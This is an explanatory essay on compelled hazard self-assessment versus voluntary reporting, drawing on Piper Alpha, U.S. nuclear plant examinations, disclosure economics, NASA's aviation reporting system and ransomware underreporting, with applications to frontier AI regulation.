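# Compelled hazard self-assessment and voluntary reporting: what each reveals, in infrastructure and in AI development

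## What is a compelled hazard self-assessment, and what is it compared with?

In a compelled hazard self-assessment, a company or public body studies the dangers in its own system because a law or a regulator's order requires it to. For decades, governments have required these assessments for nuclear plants, chemical works and oil platforms, and since 2025 some have required a version of them from the companies that build the most capable AI models. The usual alternative is voluntary reporting, in which an organisation or its staff share what they know about hazards and incidents without a legal duty to do so.

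The *operator* is whoever runs the hazardous system and answers to a regulator for it, such as an oil company, a water utility or an AI developer. A *hazard* is something in the system that could cause serious harm, such as a badly placed valve, whether or not it has done so yet. An *event report* covers only what has already happened, such as an accident, a near miss or a security breach.

### Piper Alpha and the American letter

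The best-known British regime followed a gas explosion on 6 July 1988 on Piper Alpha, a North Sea platform operated by the oil company Occidental. The fires that followed the explosion destroyed the platform, and the disaster killed 167 people, including two rescuers (Pape, 1992, *The Role of QRA in Offshore Safety Cases*). The government appointed Lord Cullen, a Scottish judge, to hold a public inquiry, and John Wakeham, the Secretary of State for Energy, presented the result to the House of Commons in November 1990. Hansard (1990), the official record of debates, contains his statement and the exchanges after it.

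The authorities already knew a lot about Piper Alpha's safety problems before the disaster. Inspectors had visited regularly and found deficiencies, some of which led to a successful prosecution. A fatal accident in 1987 had exposed a breakdown in Occidental's permit-to-work system, the paperwork that keeps people from using equipment while someone else is repairing it, and a court fined the company. After the disaster a year later, the department's investigators identified possible failings in the same system as one element in it. Cullen criticized the regulator for paying too little attention to how Occidental managed safety as a whole, and the company's senior managers for being too easily satisfied that all was well.

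He made 106 recommendations. The first was that the law should require the operator to submit a *safety case* for each of its installations (quoted in full in Thompson and Taylor, 2018, *Are Safety Cases past their sell by date?*). A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. Hopkins (2012), in *Explaining "Safety Case"*, takes the word "case" literally, as an argument the operator makes to the regulator about how it found its hazards, how it assessed the risks and why it chose one control over another. The regulator then accepts or rejects the argument. Parliament's regulations followed in 1992, and from the end of November 1995 nobody could lawfully run an installation in British waters without an accepted case (Health and Safety Executive, 1995, *An interim evaluation of the Offshore Installation (Safety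 Case) Regulations 1992*).

The idea predates Cullen, and the nuclear and chemical industries used it before the offshore industry did. *Safety Cases* (Wilkinson, 2002) traces it to British nuclear licensing under an Act of 1965, and to 1984 rules that required chemical manufacturers to write a safety report on their own sites. Those rules came after an explosion at Flixborough in England in 1974 and a major environmental disaster at Seveso in Italy in 1976.

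The American regime began on 23 November 1988, when the Nuclear Regulatory Commission sent a letter, *Individual Plant Examination for Severe Accident Vulnerabilities* (1988), to every company that held a licence to run a power reactor or a permit to build one. In it, the Commission restated its 1985 conclusion that existing plants posed no undue risk. But close studies of individual plants had shown that such work finds plant-specific weaknesses that owners can fix cheaply. The Commission therefore told each company to examine its own plants and send in the results within three years, which it estimated would take an average of 8,100 person-hours per response.

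This was close enough to an order to be called one. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission "requested" the examination, but did so under a regulation that put the answers under oath, and its chairman, opening a briefing, spoke of a letter "requiring" each licensee to perform it. The work began in August 1989, when the Commission's *Initiation of The Individual Plant Examination For Severe Accident Vulnerabilities* (1989) gave licensees 60 days to propose a method and a schedule.

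The Commission accepted more than one method. The first on its list was *probabilistic risk assessment*, which calculates how likely serious accidents are from the failure rates of parts and the ways failures combine. It has three levels. Level I estimates how often the reactor core would be damaged. Level II traces the damage into the containment building and estimates what would escape. Level III traces the release over the surrounding land and estimates the harm to health. Plants that chose this method had to complete at least Level I and add an analysis of the containment.

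### Looking and telling

Both regimes combine two duties that people often confuse. The duty to look requires the operator to find out what could go wrong, and the duty to tell requires it to hand over what it knows.

A law can require a firm to investigate its hazards thoroughly but disclose little about them. *Management-Based Regulation* (Coglianese and Lazer, 2003) describes the American rules for meat and poultry plants, under which a firm must identify the hazards at each step of its process and write a plan for controlling them. The firm does not need the government to approve the plan before it starts work, though inspectors have a right to read the plan and the records later. By contrast, a law that gives an operator a set number of days to report an accident requires disclosure but little investigation. An operator that has never studied its exposure to flooding has nothing to report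 under such a law, and does not break it by staying silent.

Coglianese and Lazer use the term *management-based regulation* for rules that require an operator to analyse its risks and plan for them but let the operator choose the measures. They distinguish these from rules meant to inform the public, though they concede that the two overlap. A firm has to gather figures before it can publish them, and managers who see the figures may start to worry, so Coglianese and Lazer count a disclosure rule that aims at this effect as an elementary form of management-based regulation. The distinction between analysing risks and disclosing information is therefore a little blurred, but an accident count is still very different from a hazard analysis.

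The amount disclosed to outsiders also varies. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission asked each plant to submit the results of its examination and keep the detailed documentation in its own files for the life of the licence. In the extreme case, no outsider sees the study. The British air force wrote a safety case for its Nimrod aircraft and approved it internally. Hopkins recounts that the case failed to identify the hazards that led to the loss of a Nimrod over Afghanistan in 2006.

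### Four combinations

Crossing the duty with the kind of information gives four cases.

| | Study of hazards | Event report |
|---|---|---|
| **Compelled** | The British offshore safety case; the American plant examinations | Incident reports under California's AI statute |
| **Voluntary** | Risk assessments that American nuclear plants already had in 1988 | An offshore worker's call to the inspectors' hotline |

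The compelled event report is the most familiar of these. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the most capable AI models, gives developers 15 days to report a serious incident, and New York's RAISE Act gives them 72 hours, according to *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026).

Some operators study their hazards voluntarily. In its letter, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission noted that many licensees already had a probabilistic risk assessment, or something like it, before there was any general requirement for one. But voluntary action can still be a response to expected regulation. Wilkinson describes an offshore operator that anticipated the safety case regulations and moved its workers' sleeping quarters to a separate structure at the end of a 70-metre bridge before any rule required it.

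In answers in the Commons, Wakeham listed the hotline among the new arrangements for offshore workers to raise safety issues and call in inspectors. It is voluntary reporting because no worker has to call, but it is an imperfect example because workers can report a hazard, such as a worn cable, as easily as a fire that has already happened.

The table also shows how a comparison can go wrong. A safety case and a hotline differ in both legal duty and depth of study. If the safety case reveals more hazards, that may be because the law required it or because a team of engineers spent months on it. A fair test of compulsion has to compare studies of equal depth, some required by law and some not. The American letter came close to creating such a test, since plants with an existing assessment could submit it while the others had to start from nothing. The examples in this section show what the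 instruments are, but none isolates the effect of either factor.

### One pumping station, four ways

Imagine a water utility with a pumping station on a river bank. It is forty years old. Electricity comes from the grid, and a diesel generator in the basement stands by for power cuts. The station has three problems:

- **A known fault.** One of the discharge valves sticks, and the maintenance crew has learned to work around it.
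- **A near miss.** During a power cut last winter the generator started only at the third attempt, minutes before the supply tank ran dry.
- **A flood risk nobody has calculated.** If the river rose high enough to enter the basement, it would put the generator and the electrical switchgear out of action together.

Suppose first that the utility relies on voluntary event reports. The near miss is reported if someone on shift that night chooses to write it up. The valve might also be reported if a frustrated worker calls the regulator, although that would strictly be a hazard report, since no event has occurred. The flood risk goes unreported because nobody is thinking about it.

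If event reports were compulsory, the utility would have to report the near miss only if it fit the legal definition. A rule about interruptions to supply would not cover it, because the water never stopped flowing. Small changes in wording matter a good deal. The British offshore regulations define the major accidents that a safety case must cover, and Thompson and Taylor print the successive definitions. In 1992 a fire or explosion counted if it involved death or serious injury. The 2015 text adds those with "a significant potential to cause" either. Under wording like the 2015 text, the utility would have to report the near miss. The reports would still omit the flood, because it has not happened.

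A voluntary study can find all three problems. Engineers who walk through the station will see the valve, and they will learn about the generator from the logbook. Whether they look at the river depends on what the utility has asked and paid for. If they find a problem that is expensive to fix, the utility may shelve the report.

The flood shows the value of calculation. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that the grid fails for long enough to matter once in five years, or 0.2 times a year, and that the generator fails to start one time in fifty. Multiplying the two gives a total loss of power 0.004 times a year, or once in 250 years. But this assumes that the two failures are independent, and a flood would cause both. If the river reaches the basement once in a hundred years on average, the flood alone adds 0.01 losses a year, two and a half times the figure the engineers got by multiplying.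 Experience would give little warning of this, because with a yearly chance of one in a hundred, the chance that a forty-year-old station has never seen such a flood is about two in three.

A compelled study adds an obligation to do this work and give the regulator the results. It can still miss the flood, because the regulator decides the scope. In 1988, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission asked for studies only of accidents that begin inside the plant, including internal flooding, and left external floods and earthquakes for a later round. A pumping station given the same scope would have studied flooding from its own pipes but not from the river.

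Wilkinson describes a real case of the third kind of problem. The operator of a 1970s platform had modified it to take an extra pipeline. While preparing the safety case, the operator realised that long stretches of pressure-relief pipework had no emergency shutdown valves, and spent about £6 million fixing this. No pipe had failed, so there was no event to report. The case doesn't show whether an equally thorough voluntary study would also have found the gap.

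### Why the regulator needs the operator

A shortage of inspectors is part of the reason the regulator doesn't do the study itself, which would be simpler. In the Commons debate, Frank Dobson, for the opposition, said there were 217 North Sea installations and eight full-time field inspectors at the time of Piper Alpha, or about 27 installations per inspector. Wakeham replied that the department had 60 inspectors by the time of the debate and was recruiting more.

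More inspectors would help only up to a point, though. Wilkinson argues that a regulator can never be present all the time, and that even if it were, it would not be running the installation. The people who run it know which alarms and procedures are routinely ignored. Coglianese and Lazer make the general point that management-based rules leave decisions to those who know most about the risks and possible remedies. The drawback is that the regulator learns about the danger mainly from the party that has to pay for the remedy.

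The dependence is stronger for AI. A *frontier developer* is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models; statutes define the category by the amount of computing used in training and sometimes by revenue. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists information that these companies have and outsiders mostly lack: the data used to train a model, the safety problems that arose during its development, and its performance on internal tests. Companies have decent reasons for some of this secrecy, including the security of the models.

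The gap is widest for models that a developer uses only inside the company. Once a model is on sale, customers, researchers, journalists and competitors test it, and its faults tend to become public. Kwon and Casper point out that internal use produces no such signals, so a regulator cannot reliably establish which systems exist, let alone what they can do. These may also be the systems that most need watching, since developers often run them with fewer safeguards and can give them powers no customer gets, such as starting new training runs. Kwon and Casper contrast this with nuclear plants, where federal inspectors work on site with live access to monitoring data. They analyze laws and company statements, and do not measure how many hazards regulators have missed. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) gives a fair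 indication of how little outsiders now see, because it calls for developers to disclose items ranging from the models' capabilities and uses to the safeguards on them and how the company governs them.

Another difference is that an AI developer may not yet know how to look for some of the hazards in its own models, which weakens its position as well as the regulator's. An oil company can find out where its pipework lacks a valve by sending someone to look. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* treats developers' secrecy as a separate problem from basic gaps in the science of how these models work. Because of those gaps, a developer that hands over everything it knows may still leave out an important hazard.

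## Why might an operator not look for a hazard, or not report one?

An operator can overlook a hazard by accident, because the science is young or because nobody thought about a nearby river. It can also decide not to look, because a study costs money and a bad finding may cost much more in repairs, lawsuits and lost customers. Economists have a theory of this that they developed mostly for sellers and buyers, but it applies fairly well to operators and regulators. It began with the optimistic result that disclosure laws are unnecessary, because buyers will infer from a firm's silence that it has something to hide.

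### Why silence can give bad news away

*The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) makes the argument with boxes of apples. Each box holds up to 100 apples. The seller knows the number, and the buyers know that he knows it. He may say as little as he likes but may not lie. If he says there are at least six, the buyers conclude that there are exactly six, because with seven he could have said "at least seven" and charged more. By the same reasoning, if he says nothing, they conclude that the box is empty. Buyers always assume the worst that the seller's words allow, so he does best by stating the true number.

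In what economists call *unravelling*, the seller with the best news among many discloses it, which lowers the average for those still silent and gives the next best a reason to disclose, and so on down to the worst. The result also holds for a monopolist who will never see his customers again, a case that interested Grossman more because that seller has the most to gain from misleading them.

In the same year, Milgrom (1981) reached the same conclusion in *Good News and Bad News*, in a form closer to regulation. In what he calls a persuasion game, an interested party, such as a salesman or a regulated firm, tries to sway a decision-maker, such as a consumer or a regulator, by choosing which data to disclose. The interested party can withhold data but can't falsify them. The decision-maker responds with extreme scepticism, assuming that anything missing is very unfavourable, so the interested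 party does best to disclose everything that matters.

If a safety regulator could get operators to disclose hazards by assuming the worst about those that stayed silent, it would hardly need the power to order studies. It could treat every water utility that had not reported its flood risk as one that floods, and utilities with less risk would report it to correct that assumption.

Milgrom noted that his argument depends on the regulator being able to verify each piece of data and also the statement "I have reported everything I know". He suggested that others study the case where the buyer doesn't know how many pieces of data the seller has. He found that when the buyer has time for only some of the data, the seller reports the most favourable pieces, as many as the buyer can take in. Similarly, an inspector who can read only twenty pages of a thousand-page file, and lets the operator pick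 them, should expect the twenty most favourable to the operator.

### When outsiders can't tell who has looked

A utility that has studied its flood risk and disliked the answer can stay silent, and outsiders may be unable to tell it from a utility that never studied the risk. *Optimal disclosure decisions when there are penalties for nondisclosure* reviews models going back to 1985 that start from the idea that firms with bad enough news can pass for firms with no news.

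An invented example shows how well utilities with high risks can hide among those that never looked. Suppose 100 utilities have flood risks spread evenly from 0 to 100. Seventy-five have studied their risk, 25 have not, and outsiders can't tell which are which. A utility that knows its risk will publish it only if it is lower than the average outsiders assume for the silent utilities, which settles at about 67. Fifty of the utilities that studied their risk found it to be below 67, so they publish. The other 25 that studied it, with an average risk of about 83, stay silent, as do the 25 that never looked, whose average is 50. The silent utilities together average about 67, as outsiders assumed, so none has a reason to change its decision.

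A few ignorant firms are enough to stop the unravelling. If 96 of the 100 had looked, 16 of them could still hide among the four that hadn't.

In *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks*, Polinsky and Shavell (2010) describe how firms with bad news benefit from being mistaken for ignorant ones. Outsiders therefore think the ignorant firms are worse than they are, and those firms would love to prove that they have never looked. Polinsky and Shavell consider having an auditor certify a firm's ignorance, but reject the idea because no auditor could discover what a firm knows. A state enforcing a duty to disclose faces the same problem, which they admit is awkward for their model. They answer that the state can compel testimony under oath, much as the American nuclear regulator did in 1988, and back its demands with criminal penalties.

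### How a duty to disclose can discourage looking

Requiring firms to disclose whatever they know can discourage them from testing. In *Quality Testing and Disclosure*, Matthews and Postlewaite (1985) found that "only if disclosure is mandatory will a seller not test and disclose". Without a duty to disclose, buyers suspect a silent seller of hiding a bad result whether or not he has tested, so he may as well test and hope for a good one. When sellers obey such a duty, buyers can infer that a silent seller has not tested. He can therefore skip the test, and buyers will treat his product as average.

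Polinsky and Shavell add a cost of studying, which differs from firm to firm, and ask what a study is worth to the firm that pays for it. Write h for the harm that customers can expect from the product, π(h) for the firm's profit when they believe the harm is h, and m for the harm they assume when a firm is silent. E stands for the average over everything the study might find. The value of looking is then:

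- with a duty to disclose, E[π(h)] − π(E[h]);
- without one, E[max(π(h) − π(m), 0)].

The max in the second line represents the firm's freedom to withhold its report, so a result worse than m does it no harm. This freedom is one reason looking is always worth more without a duty to disclose. The other is that when disclosure is voluntary, a firm that never looks is worse off, because its customers suspect it of hiding something.

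If each point of risk that outsiders attribute to one of the 100 utilities costs it one unit of profit, then without a duty to disclose, a study is worth about 22 units to the utility that commissions it. With the duty, the study is worth nothing, because good and bad results cancel out on average. No utility then pays for a study, and the number of published figures falls from 50 to none. In Polinsky and Shavell's own model, the duty leaves some incentive to look, because a firm that knows its risk can set a better price. They calculate that when demand is linear, this incentive is half of what the information is worth to society.

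They conclude that either rule can be better. A duty to disclose makes public everything that firms know, but firms learn more when disclosure is voluntary. Their comparison leaves out a safety consideration on each side. The extra information that reaches the public under voluntary disclosure is all good news, which helps a shopper choose a product but does little for a regulator trying to find the plant that will flood. On the other hand, firms in the model choose their precautions before they learn the risk, so no study ever leads to a repair. A real operator can make the public safer by finding a fault and fixing it, even without telling anyone.

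Some economists think the worry about discouraging studies is overdone. In the model in *Acquisition and Disclosure of Information Prior to Sale* (Shavell 1994), voluntary disclosure leads people to spend too much on acquiring information, and a duty to disclose is the better rule for sellers. *Disclosure Rules in Contract Law* replies that results favouring the duty depend on buyer and seller starting out equally ignorant. When owners know more about their assets before any investigation, as they usually do, a duty to disclose no longer produces the best outcome. Operators also have this kind of prior knowledge. A pumping station's crew already knows that a valve sticks, and a manager who has seen the river flood the car park has a fair idea of what a flood study would find. Operators who already suspect what a study would find may have the most reason to avoid it.

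Marinovic and Varas (2016), in *No news is good news*, find that the risk of being sued for withholding bad news also leads firms to disclose less good news. If outsiders trust the courts to bring out bad news, a quiet firm already looks sound and has less reason to disclose good news. Marinovic and Varas still think stricter law may be an efficient way to get information out of firms.

All of these difficulties arise because firms are free not to look for hazards. Polinsky and Shavell note in passing that if a government could perfectly control how much firms investigate, it should require them to disclose what they find, because the requirement would no longer discourage them from investigating. This is the best theoretical argument for compelled self-assessment, which requires firms to investigate as well as report. But Polinsky and Shavell doubt that regulators know enough to do this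 well. They point out that American rules require bicycle manufacturers to test their brakes for a 150-pound rider but not a heavier one, and don't require them to test how long the cables last. Mattress makers must expose a mattress to a flame for 30 minutes, but need not find out whether the smoke is poisonous.

### Making it cheaper to own up

Other economists ask what would make an operator report wrongdoing it already knows about. *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* (Kaplow and Shavell, 1994) models an authority that examines people at random and fines the offenders it finds. An offender who confesses pays a smaller, certain penalty instead. He will confess if that penalty is no more than the full fine multiplied by the chance of being caught. If the fine is 100 and the chance is one in ten, he will confess if the penalty is 10 but not if it is 11.

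If the fine for confessing is exactly 10, a would-be polluter expects to pay 10 whether or not he confesses, so pollution is no more attractive than before. The authority saves the cost of investigating those who confess, and risk-averse offenders avoid the chance of a larger fine. Kaplow and Shavell think that real legal systems miss much of this benefit because they offer only modest discounts even where the chance of being caught is low. Reducing the fine from 100 to 60 won't persuade an offender to confess if staying silent costs him 10 on average.

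The same calculation applies to an operator that has found a hazard and is deciding whether to report it, but much less to one that hasn't looked. Kaplow and Shavell mention that some people fail to report because they don't know what they have done. A firm may not realise, for instance, that a chemical it uses is on the list of toxic substances. Reducing the penalty for operators that report won't prompt such a firm to come forward. Amnesties for operators that report their own failings can still encourage looking indirectly, by making the consequences of finding a hazard less severe, but the size of that effect depends on what else keeps operators from looking.

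### A worked example

Suppose an operator's system has a hazard with probability 0.2. A deep study costs 2 and always finds the hazard if there is one. Repairing it costs 10. If it is not repaired, it will cause 60 in damage to society as a whole, including 15 to the operator. These figures are invented, and the units could be millions of pounds.

With no rules, the operator considers only its own costs. The study costs 2 and has a one-in-five chance of finding the hazard. If it does, the operator spends 10 to avoid losing 15, a gain of 5. The study is therefore worth 0.2 × 5 − 2 = −1 to the operator, so it doesn't commission one. For society, each find is worth 60 − 10 = 50, so the study would be worth 0.2 × 50 − 2 = 8. The operator skips the study because it would pay for all of the study and the fix but bears only a quarter of the damage, not because it is hiding anything.

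Now suppose the operator must disclose any hazard it finds, and that disclosure costs it a further 20 in compensation, higher premiums and business lost to competitors. Finding a hazard now leaves it 15 worse off, even though the repair itself pays, so looking is worth 0.2 × (5 − 20) − 2 = −5. The duty doesn't change the operator's behaviour here, since it wasn't going to look anyway, but it changes the reason for not looking. Without the duty, the operator would have accepted a study that cost less than 1, but now it would refuse even a free one, which would leave it 3 worse off on average. This is deliberate ignorance in the strict sense, because the operator would pay not to know.

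So the regulator orders a study. A missing report is easy to notice, so the operator will hand in something. It can choose the deep study, worth −5, or a shallow one that costs 0.5 and finds the hazard one time in ten when there is one. The shallow study finds a hazard with probability 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02, so it is worth 0.02 × (5 − 20) − 0.5 = −0.8.

| | Value to the operator | Value to society |
|---|---|---|
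| No study | 0 | 0 |
| Deep study, no duty to disclose | −1 | 8 |
| Deep study, finds disclosed | −5 | 8 |
| Shallow study, finds disclosed | −0.8 | 0.5 |

(The last column treats the 20 as money that moves from the operator to other people. If it were a real loss, such as a plant standing idle, the deep study with disclosure would be worth 4 to society and the shallow one 0.1.)

The operator is better off by 4.2 with the shallow study, so it will do the deep one only if the expected penalty for a shallow study, which is the fine multiplied by the chance of detection, is more than 4.2. A regulator that recognises half of all shallow studies therefore needs a fine above 8.4, and one that recognises one in fifty needs a fine above 210, which may be more than the operator owns. Kaplow and Shavell cap fines at the offender's wealth for this reason. With a cap of 100 and a one-in-fifty chance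 of detection, the expected penalty can't exceed 2, which is too low to make the operator choose the deep study.

Compelling operators to study hazards without verifying their work therefore produces shallow studies. A shallow study has a value of 0.5 to society, a sixteenth of the value of a deep one. When a shallow study finds nothing, the chance that the hazard is there falls only from 20 per cent to about 18 per cent, but a regulator that mistakes the study for a deep one will think the chance is zero.

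The example also separates the effect of the legal duty from the effect of the study's depth. Adding the duty to disclose changes the operator's result from −1 to −5 for a study of the same depth. Under the same legal duties, the operator's choice between −5 and −0.8 is a choice of how deep the study goes. Because the numbers are invented, they show only the direction of the incentives, not how strong they are for actual operators.

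The preference for undemanding tests isn't unique to these figures. *Test Design*, a theoretical paper on sellers who choose how to test their own products, predicts that simple pass/fail certificates will dominate such a market, and that a social planner could do better by raising the standard. An operator could also do the deep study and then make the results look better than they were. Researchers have measured this temptation in banks and examined it in a trial of auditors.

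### What would change the answer

The most important number in the example is the operator's loss of 15. If the operator had to pay for all the damage, its loss would be 60. Even with the duty to disclose, the deep study would then be worth 0.2 × (50 − 20) − 2 = 4 to it, and the shallow study 0.1, so it would choose the deep study without being ordered to. The operator's choice changes at a loss of 40, or two-thirds of the damage.

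The kind of liability matters as well as the amount. Under *strict liability*, a firm pays for the harm it causes however careful it was. Polinsky and Shavell show that customers who can count on full compensation don't care what the firm knows, so the duty to disclose stops discouraging studies. Some of the 20 would disappear too. Under *negligence*, a firm pays only if it fell below the legal standard of care. A firm that meets the standard pays nothing and has the same incentives as if there were no liability. Under either rule, an operator can't pay more than it has. An operator worth 30 that is strictly liable for damage of 60 has reason to avoid losing only 30, which in this example is too little. Since the worst accidents are the most likely to bankrupt whoever caused them, liability is the weakest motive to study the hazards that regulators care about most.

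Reputation can encourage or discourage an operator from looking for hazards. In the example, reputational damage is part of the 20 that the operator loses if it finds one. If an amnesty and forgiving customers removed the whole 20, the deep study would be worth −1 and the shallow one −0.4. The operator would still prefer the shallow study, but by 0.6 rather than 4.2. The regulator would therefore still need to check, but a seventh of the expected penalty would be enough.

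Suppose instead that the 20 stays and that customers or insurers reward a clean report with 10. If they can't judge the depth of a study, the reward favours the shallow study by a further 1.8, because a deep study comes back clean 80 per cent of the time and a shallow one 98 per cent. If they can judge depth and reward only deep studies, the deep study becomes worth −5 + 8 = 3, and the operator does it. The unravelling argument then applies again, because outsiders can see who has looked.

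The last assumption is that knowing about the hazard is worth only 5 to the operator. It is worth more for some hazards, such as the cheaply fixed weaknesses behind the American letter of 1988. If repair cost 1 instead of 10, each find would be worth 14, and an operator with no duty to disclose would choose to look because it would gain 0.8. A trivial fault may also cause little scandal. If the operator had to disclose, but disclosure cost 2 instead of 20, the deep study would still be worth 0.4 and beat the shallow one. An order to study such hazards would add little, because a sensible operator would already be studying them. If the theory is right, compelled studies should do better than voluntary ones mainly on hazards that look expensive in advance, and only where somebody checks how deep the study went.

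## What does voluntary reporting miss?

Theory predicts that operators will not report hazards that look expensive to fix. This is hard to test because unfiled reports leave no trace. Measuring what voluntary reporters leave out requires a second source that doesn't depend on their cooperation, such as an inspector's notes or, in one case, a criminal gang's own records. A second source may also show whether the information was missing because nobody knew it, because somebody withheld it, or because a warning came too late for the people who needed it.

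### A warning that stayed inside one airline

In October 1974 a United Airlines crew had an incident that foreshadowed a crash that December. The pilots told their company but, according to NASA (2021), had no way to warn other airlines. In the December crash, the crew of TWA Flight 514 misunderstood an instruction from air traffic control while approaching Dulles airport, outside Washington, and descended below the minimum safe altitude. The aircraft hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. United's pilots had reported the hazard voluntarily, but the report stayed within their company and did not reach TWA's crew.

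The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, started a national reporting programme the next year. It soon decided that an independent body with no enforcement powers would receive more reports than it would, according to the National Research Council's *An Assessment of NASA's National Aviation Operations Monitoring Service* (2009). NASA took over the job, and its Aviation Safety Reporting System opened in April 1976. Pilots, air traffic controllers, cabin crew and mechanics can use it to report hazardous situations as well as things that went wrong.

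According to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*, two analysts screen each report within five working days, and an analyst may call the reporter with questions. NASA then removes everything that could identify the reporter, returns the slip bearing the reporter's name as proof of filing, and destroys the original report.

The FAA won't fine a pilot or suspend the pilot's certificate for an inadvertent breach if the pilot sent NASA a report within ten days, though it may still find that the pilot broke a rule. This waiver of penalties doesn't cover crimes, accidents or a lack of competence, and it doesn't apply if the FAA has found another violation by the pilot in the previous five years.

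In Kaplow and Shavell's model, offenders confess when confessing costs them less than the fine they expect. Here a pilot who files a report gives up only the time it takes to write, and benefits if the FAA learns about the breach some other way. A pilot who suspects that a controller noticed the mistake therefore has the best reason to file. According to a publication of the Transportation Research Board, an American research body, immunity is a strong motivation but not the only one, since people also report events that broke no rule.

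People who trust a voluntary reporting system may describe things that never come out in an accident inquiry. NASA's *Acquisition and Use of Incident Data* points out that crew members who survive a crash face "potentially staggering consequences" if they admit an error, and that investigators often have to work from incomplete facts. Incidents are far more common than accidents, and the people involved are alive to describe them.

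Flight recorders give a more complete record than voluntary reports. Several airlines began analysing their recordings routinely in the 1990s, and the data can cover every flight by a properly equipped aircraft. But the National Research Council notes that these data don't reveal what the pilot intended. A law could make every airline hand over its recordings, but it would be much harder to make a pilot admit to having been tired and misread a chart. A duty to confess might well discourage the pilot from writing anything down.

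Voluntary reports can also draw attention to hazards that comply with the rules. In 2023 NASA issued an alert about taxiway markings at Los Angeles airport. The airport replied that the area met the standards but that the markings could be hard to see in bad weather. It promised to enlarge a painted X and move it closer to the runway. An inspector checking against the standards would presumably have passed the area. Another alert that year concerned two official charts that gave different directions for aircraft to circle while waiting near a radio beacon. The FAA confirmed the discrepancy and expected to correct the charts by October.

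By the end of 2023, NASA had issued 7,436 such alerts, about one for every 278 reports it had received. The number of alerts does not measure how many hazards were removed, because NASA cannot order repairs and it chose the two cases above as examples of success.

### Two million reports and no rate

The number of voluntary reports doesn't measure how dangerous flying is, because it depends on how many people fly, how many of them know about the scheme and how many choose to report. NASA's aviation reporting programme received about 400 reports a month when it began and 8,841 a month in 2023, for a total of 2,068,784. Flying did not become 22 times as dangerous over that period. Reports fell by 39 per cent from 2019 to 2020, when the pandemic kept much of the world's fleet on the ground, but this doesn't show that flying became safer.

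The National Research Council concluded that voluntary reports can help people understand and improve safety but can't produce statistically valid measures of it. People choose whether to report, so nobody knows what fraction of events gets reported, and that fraction can differ between kinds of event.

Counts of voluntary reports can mislead about how common a problem is and whether it is growing. Suppose crews fly at the wrong altitude 1,000 times a year and report half of these errors, because controllers usually notice them and crews want the immunity that reporting brings. Suppose they also make 5,000 mistakes a year because they are tired, and report 2 per cent of them. The database will contain 500 altitude errors and 100 mistakes from tiredness, so the rarer problem will look five times as common as the other. If crews then start to report 60 per cent of altitude errors, the count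 will rise by a fifth even if they make the same number of errors.

SKYbrary's *Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS)* also advises caution with statistics based on these reports alone. It notes that many airlines that monitor flight data give pilots incentives to explain an alert to the airline in writing, which may change what they report to NASA. A trend in the reports could therefore come from a change in an airline's personnel policy.

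The National Research Council found nobody had shown that any of the usual incident measures predict fatal accidents, so even a complete count of minor events would be an uncertain guide to the next crash. Voluntary reports can still describe how things go wrong. Since 2007, NASA and the FAA have used them to study cases where one aircraft flies into another's turbulent wake, including the spacing between the two, the runway layout and the consequences.

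When a crew files no report, a voluntary system provides no way to tell whether they noticed nothing or noticed a problem and kept quiet.

### The gang's own records

The FBI got a much better view of unreported attacks when it infiltrated Hive, a gang that sold *ransomware*, software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays. In July 2022 agents gained secret access to the gang's control panel, and for seven months they used it to identify victims and give them the keys to unlock their files. When the FBI's director, Christopher Wray, announced the operation in January 2023, he said that only about 20 per cent of Hive's victims over those months had reported potential issues to law enforcement (Rev, *Attorney General Merrick Garland Makes Ransomware Announcement Transcript*, 2023).

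This figure is rare in the study of reporting because it covers the victims who stayed silent without depending on any of them to speak up. A hospital whose files have been locked and which has received a ransom demand knows that something has happened, so most of the four-fifths who didn't report must have withheld the information. There were exceptions. The FBI warned one university before the gang had deployed its ransomware, and the university might otherwise have known nothing until later.

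The 20 per cent figure is well known but uncertain. Wray gave it in a speech as an approximate share, without the count behind it. The Justice Department's *U.S. Department of Justice Disrupts Hive Ransomware Variant* (2023) reports that the gang had more than 1,500 victims in over 80 countries, and a clinic abroad could have told its local police without the FBI hearing of it. The share of victims who told somebody in authority may therefore have been higher than 20 per cent, though it would have to be several times higher to change the conclusion.

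The FBI's *Internet Crime Report 2023* (2024) repeated the figure to explain why the bureau considered its own totals conservative. The bureau received 880,418 complaints in 2023, with potential losses of more than $12.5 billion. Multiplying these numbers by five would be a mistake, because they cover every kind of internet crime, and someone who has lost their savings to fraud may be more willing to call the police than a company that has lost its customers' records.

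Officials had already spent several years trying to ease victims' worries about reporting, according to Axios' *FBI wants more ransomware victims to report attacks* (2023). At the press conference, Deputy Attorney General Lisa Monaco told victims that it "pays to come forward". In Hive's case it did, as keys from the FBI let a school district in Texas avoid a $5 million ransom and a hospital in Louisiana avoid one of $3 million. But victims couldn't have known this when deciding whether to call, because the operation had to stay secret to work. The agents also found and helped many victims who had never reported.

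The Hive case shows how much information can go missing when victims choose whether to report, but not how much of it a legal duty would have recovered, because there is no matching group of Hive's victims who were under one. The missing information also concerned attacks that had already happened. The gang's records could not show whether the victims had studied their defences beforehand, or what they had found.

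### Required and voluntary reports in the Gulf of Mexico

American offshore regulation comes closer to allowing a comparison, because the same industry has both voluntary and compulsory reports. In 2010, the explosion on the Deepwater Horizon rig killed 11 people and spilled about 4.9 million barrels of oil. One of the main recommendations afterwards was that companies should report near misses. The offshore regulator, the Bureau of Safety and Environmental Enforcement (BSEE), describes the resulting scheme, SafeOCS, in *SafeOCS Confidential Reporting System* (2017). The scheme copied the near-miss programmes used in aviation.

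As in aviation, the reports go to a body separate from the regulator, in this case the Bureau of Transportation Statistics (BTS). BTS is a statistical agency, and the law shields the reports it receives from subpoenas, freedom-of-information requests and use in enforcement. In a presentation on the scheme, BTS promised to give the regulator its summaries at the same time as everyone else. The scheme opened in May 2015 for near misses, which companies report voluntarily. Two other parts of the scheme require companies to report equipment failures. One covers well-control equipment, especially the *blowout preventer*, a stack of valves that can seal a well in an emergency. The other covers the fail-safe valves that keep oil and gas contained during production.

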